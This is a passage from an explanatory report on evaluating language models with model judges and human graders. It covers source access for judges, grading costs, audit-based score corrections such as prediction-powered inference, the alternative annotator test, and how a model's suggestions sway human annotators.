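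In other cases, judges without the source objected to correct text. Three judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers when they had no source, and 25% to 57% when they had one. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing source. In a separate test on 1,100 claims, Claude Opus 4.8 and two cheaper models all had a balanced accuracy below 0.59 without the source document and above 0.77 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

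The researchers then had a judge without the source check each RAGTruth answer for contradictions among its own statements. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors the judge found also fell, from 0.648 to 0.299. Kumar and colleagues explain that the marked errors contradict the source but not the rest of the answer, so comparing an answer's statements with each other can't reveal them.

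The drop in false alarms is the more certain of the two results, because any complaint about an error-free answer is a false alarm. To count the errors found, a small language model had to decide whether each complaint referred to a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted words, the judge without the source appeared to find 95% of the errors even before the consistency check, mostly because it quoted so much of each answer. The number of false alarms was unusually high in both conditions because the researchers counted every complaint the judge made in any of three runs.

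Unfounded complaints do more harm when a model revises its answer in response to them. In another experiment, models wrote texts that met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After the models revised them on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions, the texts met only 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise but gave no advice, the texts met 87%.

Giving the judge more to read doesn't always help. False alarms on RAGTruth rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer when the judge was given the wrong source document. A judge of news summaries wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given the right article and 70% when also given a good reference summary, apparently because it treated any correct statement missing from the reference as an error. Adding a reference did improve accuracy on questions with a single right answer, which fits the results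 from LongJudgeBench.

A judge can find almost as many errors without the whole source, however. When Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors. With the full source, it found 92.7% and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

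## Using hand grading and model grading together

Evaluators who combine hand and model grading usually have a model grade every answer and people grade a sample, then use the people's grades to correct the model's overall score. Others show human graders a model's suggestions and let them decide. Either way, cost limits how many answers people can grade.

### What grading costs

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words and answered six questions per pair. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and individual medians ranged from under two minutes to seven. Each undergraduate received $100, or $1.67 per pair.

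Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for the grading of 640 research reports in LongJudgeBench. Each report had two annotators, or three if the first two scores were far apart, so a single grading cost at most $1.77. Graduate students who compared the benchmark's medical reviews earned about RMB 100 (roughly $14) an hour. At that rate, $1.77 pays for less than eight minutes on a research report, and the median report was 9,610 tokens long. The annotators of the research reports either earned much less than the graduate students or did not read closely, though a quicker reading may have been enough to score structure, presentation and bias.

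The medical reviews cost far more, about RMB 58,000 in total. Eight students each made 90 comparisons. If all the money paid for those 720 comparisons, each took about 48 minutes, close to the 45 minutes experts spent on each proof in QEDBENCH.

The cost of a model judge depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, grading the same 640 reports would cost about $50 with 1,000 tokens of explanation per report, or about $190 with 10,000 tokens of reasoning per report. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the annotators' pay, so most of the budget of a mixed procedure goes on the human sample.

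### An audit of 450 verdicts

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long data-analysis conversations with 2,225 requests in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared each final answer with a reference and marked it right or wrong. To check these verdicts, three people regraded 450 answers, 150 each, drawn equally from the five models and six subject areas. They followed the same instructions as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but did not see its verdicts.

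| Judge's verdict | People marked it right | People marked it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Wrong | 9 | 212 | 221 |

Raw agreement was 93.1%, and kappa was 0.86. The judge was wrong in 9.6% of its passes and 4.1% of its fails. The paper's text gives 225 passes and 225 fails, but the counts in its table add up to 229 and 221.

An evaluator can use these rates to correct a score. If the judge passes a share p of the answers, the share that people would pass is approximately:

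corrected share = p × 207/229 + (1 − p) × 9/221

The correction lowers a reported pass rate of 80% to 73.1%, but leaves one of 30% at 30.0%. With 225 passes and 225 fails, the results would be 73.0% and 29.9%. The 30% hardly changes because at that rate the judge passes about as many wrong answers as it fails right ones. The size of the audit alone makes the 73.1% uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

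Some of the 31 disagreements may be human mistakes, because only one person graded each answer. At the 5% error rate estimated for graders in the Open Proof Corpus, people would have misgraded about 22 of the 450 answers. The true number is probably lower, because comparing figures with a reference is easier than checking a proof. Still, a second person could have reviewed all 31 disagreements quickly. The audit also covers only the final answers that software extracted, so it can't be used to measure how often a final answer contradicted the analysis before it.

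### Why two corrections can disagree

The correction is sound if people audit random samples of both the passes and the fails from the same set of answers being scored. It can be very inaccurate when an evaluator applies old audit results to a new model. If the new model is better, it gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake, so fewer than 9.6% of the passes will be wrong.

The standard correction for this problem comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It relies on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true share of right answers is θ, the judge's pass rate is:

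p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Xu and colleagues deliberately sampled about as many passes as fails for the audit, but the judge passed about 41% of answers across the full benchmark. Sensitivity and specificity therefore can't be read directly from the audit table. Weighting the table to match the full benchmark gives a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 93.5%.

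| Reported pass rate | Corrected with the audit's error rates for passes and fails | Corrected with sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 41% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 73.1% | 84.1% |

One correction lowers a score of 80% by seven points, and the other raises it by four. If a new, stronger model got that score, the higher estimate of 84.1% is better, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for that model's answers.

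*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates this difference by keeping the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varying the accuracy of the human-graded sample from 25% to 75%. Of the methods compared, only the one based on sensitivity and specificity remained unbiased. The paper also gives a confidence interval for this method that accounts for the limited size of both sets of answers. On human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the method's 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

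### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on a random sample. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 2,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, people pass 62% and the judge passes 68%. The human pass rate is six percentage points lower on the sample, so the estimate for all 2,000 answers is 64%.

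Combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 human verdicts can give a much more precise estimate of the pass rate than using the human verdicts alone. If the judge and people disagree on 7% of answers, as in the LongDS-Bench audit, the standard error is about half as large, assuming a true pass rate near 50% and a very large full set of answers.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

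estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

In the example, λ = 1 gives 64%, and λ = 0 gives 62%, the result of hand grading alone. The evaluator chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a judge whose verdicts contain little information gets a weight near zero.

The correction based on sensitivity and specificity has no such protection and can be less precise than hand grading alone. By the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, when the true accuracy is 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85.4% on both to be worth using. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough for the correction to improve on hand grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark, and the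 LongDS-Bench judge would be too.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes both approaches as ways to combine a small human-graded set, which gives imprecise estimates, with a large judge-graded set, which gives biased ones. Most of these methods require evaluators to choose the sample without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings where evaluators choose the next models to compare as votes come in.

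### When a judge errs more on one model's answers

Correcting scores with error rates pooled across models can hide a judge's favouritism. Suppose two models each have a reported score of 50%, and an audit of 45 passes from each finds one wrong pass for the first model and nine for the second. If 4% of each model's fails are also wrong, the true scores are about 51% and 42%, but a pooled correction would leave the models tied. It can never change the order of models, because it adjusts every score by the same formula. Xu and colleagues report disagreements by annotator but not by model, although the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the models graded.

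In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much this can matter by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with known answers. Two other models judged the responses. In biology, Gemma actually led by 4.8 percentage points. The table shows its estimated lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
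|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, same values for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate values for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

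Correcting with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models made the comparison worse than not correcting at all, and the intervals suggested with high confidence that the wrong model was better. Using separate values for each model produced intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them.

These judges were unusually poor. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are uninformative and 1 for a perfect judge. For Mistral Large in biology, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The LongDS-Bench audit implies a J of about 0.87. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any mismatch between models.

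In mathematics, where Mistral Large's J was 0.40 and 0.52, the shared correction still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead, although the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Reporting these figures requires human grades for every model in the comparison, which removes much of the saving from a shared audit.

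### The alternative annotator test

Evaluators who want a model to replace human graders, without correcting its scores afterwards, need to decide when it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted threshold for agreement measures such as kappa or F1. Their test compares the judge with individual human annotators:

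1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 examples. With three people, this takes 150 to 300 human labels.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person and, for each example, checks whether that person's label or the judge's is closer to the labels of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. A statistical test determines whether the judge comes closer at least as often as the person, minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
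4. The evaluator repeats this for each person and adjusts for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Carl and the judge all fail the pool response that opens with "Yes" and later derives 24 hours, while Ben passes it. When Ben is left out, the judge's grade matches those of both remaining graders and Ben's matches neither, so the judge wins. When Ana is left out, her grade and the judge's both match Carl's but not Ben's, so she and the judge tie.

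Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets, none consisting specifically of long chatbot answers. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. This shows that models can sometimes replace annotators, but the count is lenient because a dataset is a success if any of up to 24 combinations of model and prompting method passes.

If a judge passes the test, that is a reason to use it with the same prompt on more examples of the same kind instead of hiring more people. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can then rely on the model's labels with confidence, which is too strong when the important errors are rare. In the earlier example, a judge passes all 100 answers, while experts fail five for contradicting themselves. If three graders all fail the same five, the judge ties with each person on 95 answers and loses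 on five. With an allowance of ten percentage points, it passes the test despite missing every contradiction. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for datasets in which one label is much more common than the others. Evaluators looking for contradictions should use that version or add more contradictory answers to the sample.

Good agreement on one set of texts also may not carry over to another. For the story comparisons, the researchers chose a judge whose scores correlated at 0.646 with human ratings of older stories. On the new pairs, it preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 cases, but those stories received only 55.2% of readers' votes for better story overall. In the 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 19 times, while readers preferred it 42.9% of the time. The readers agreed with each other little more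 than chance would predict, so their votes are not a firm standard for any single pair, but they clearly did not share the judge's near-unanimous preference.

### When human graders see a model's suggestions

A model can also suggest verdicts or point out possible errors for a person to confirm. This should save time, but graders may accept suggestions they would not have come up with themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online annotators, who labelled short excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

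One group of annotators worked without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. For the main dataset, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. There was no sign that the suggestions saved time, though the extra time may be due to annotators also having to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

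Annotators who saw the model's suggestions chose its labels more often, which significantly changed how common each label was. They also reported greater confidence in their answers. When Schroeder and colleagues used these annotators' labels as the standard for evaluating the models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. An evaluator who builds a reference set this way may therefore overestimate how well the model agrees with people.

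The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. Many excerpts had several defensible labels, and annotators who were given suggestions failed the built-in comprehension checks no more often than those who weren't. Mathematical proofs have clearer right answers, and graders in the Open Proof Corpus reported that a model's list of possible gaps could help them find real errors.

Xu and colleagues found a further hint that seeing a model's suggestion affects people's judgement. They had a model label the causes of wrong answers and asked people to check the labels. People who chose a label without seeing the model's agreed with it in 81.5% of 200 cases. When people saw the model's label and supporting evidence, they accepted the label in 89.0% of another 200 cases, even though that sample deliberately included some that were hard to classify. Seeing the label could have swayed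 them, but the evidence may also have helped them find the right one.

A sensible compromise is to have human graders record a verdict before they see the model's objections, and to keep both that verdict and any revision. The evaluator can then count how often graders changed their minds and have someone else review those cases.

### Precautions with and without evidence

Blind double grading has the best support. Schroeder and colleagues showed that seeing a model's suggestions changes people's labels, so there is good reason to hide the judge's verdicts during an audit. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements between the two graders arose because one had overlooked an error, which supports using a second grader. Grading everything twice doubles the work, but double-grading a random tenth of the answers may be enough to estimate how often graders disagree. Reviewing only the cases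 where a person and the judge disagree takes even less work, but it misses mistakes they both made.

The evidence for a written rule on contradictory answers is indirect. Thai bar examiners gave one essay widely different scores because the regulation did not cover the essay's main omission. Graders without a rule for the pool response could disagree in the same way. None of the studies described here tested whether such a rule makes graders more consistent, but writing one takes very little time.

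An "undetermined" label is also mostly sensible. The annotators in the study by Gupta and colleagues barely agreed on unfinished responses, so forcing graders to mark them right or wrong produces unreliable data. But the label only helps with problems that a grader notices, and graders in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed far more often than they reported being uncertain.

Evaluators can also ask graders to record the passage they based their verdict on. There is some evidence that this is useful with model judges, because GPT-4o's quotations from the ContraDoc documents showed that it had reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. No one has tested whether recording a passage makes human graders more accurate, but it lets a second grader check a verdict without searching the whole answer. For a contradiction, the record should include both conflicting passages.

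Releasing the full responses along with every verdict is a sensible but untested precaution. It would let readers settle small discrepancies, such as the two different pass counts in the LongDS-Bench audit, and calculate the judge's error rates for each model. Other researchers could also regrade the contradictory answers under a different rule, which is impossible if the evaluator releases only the extracted answers.
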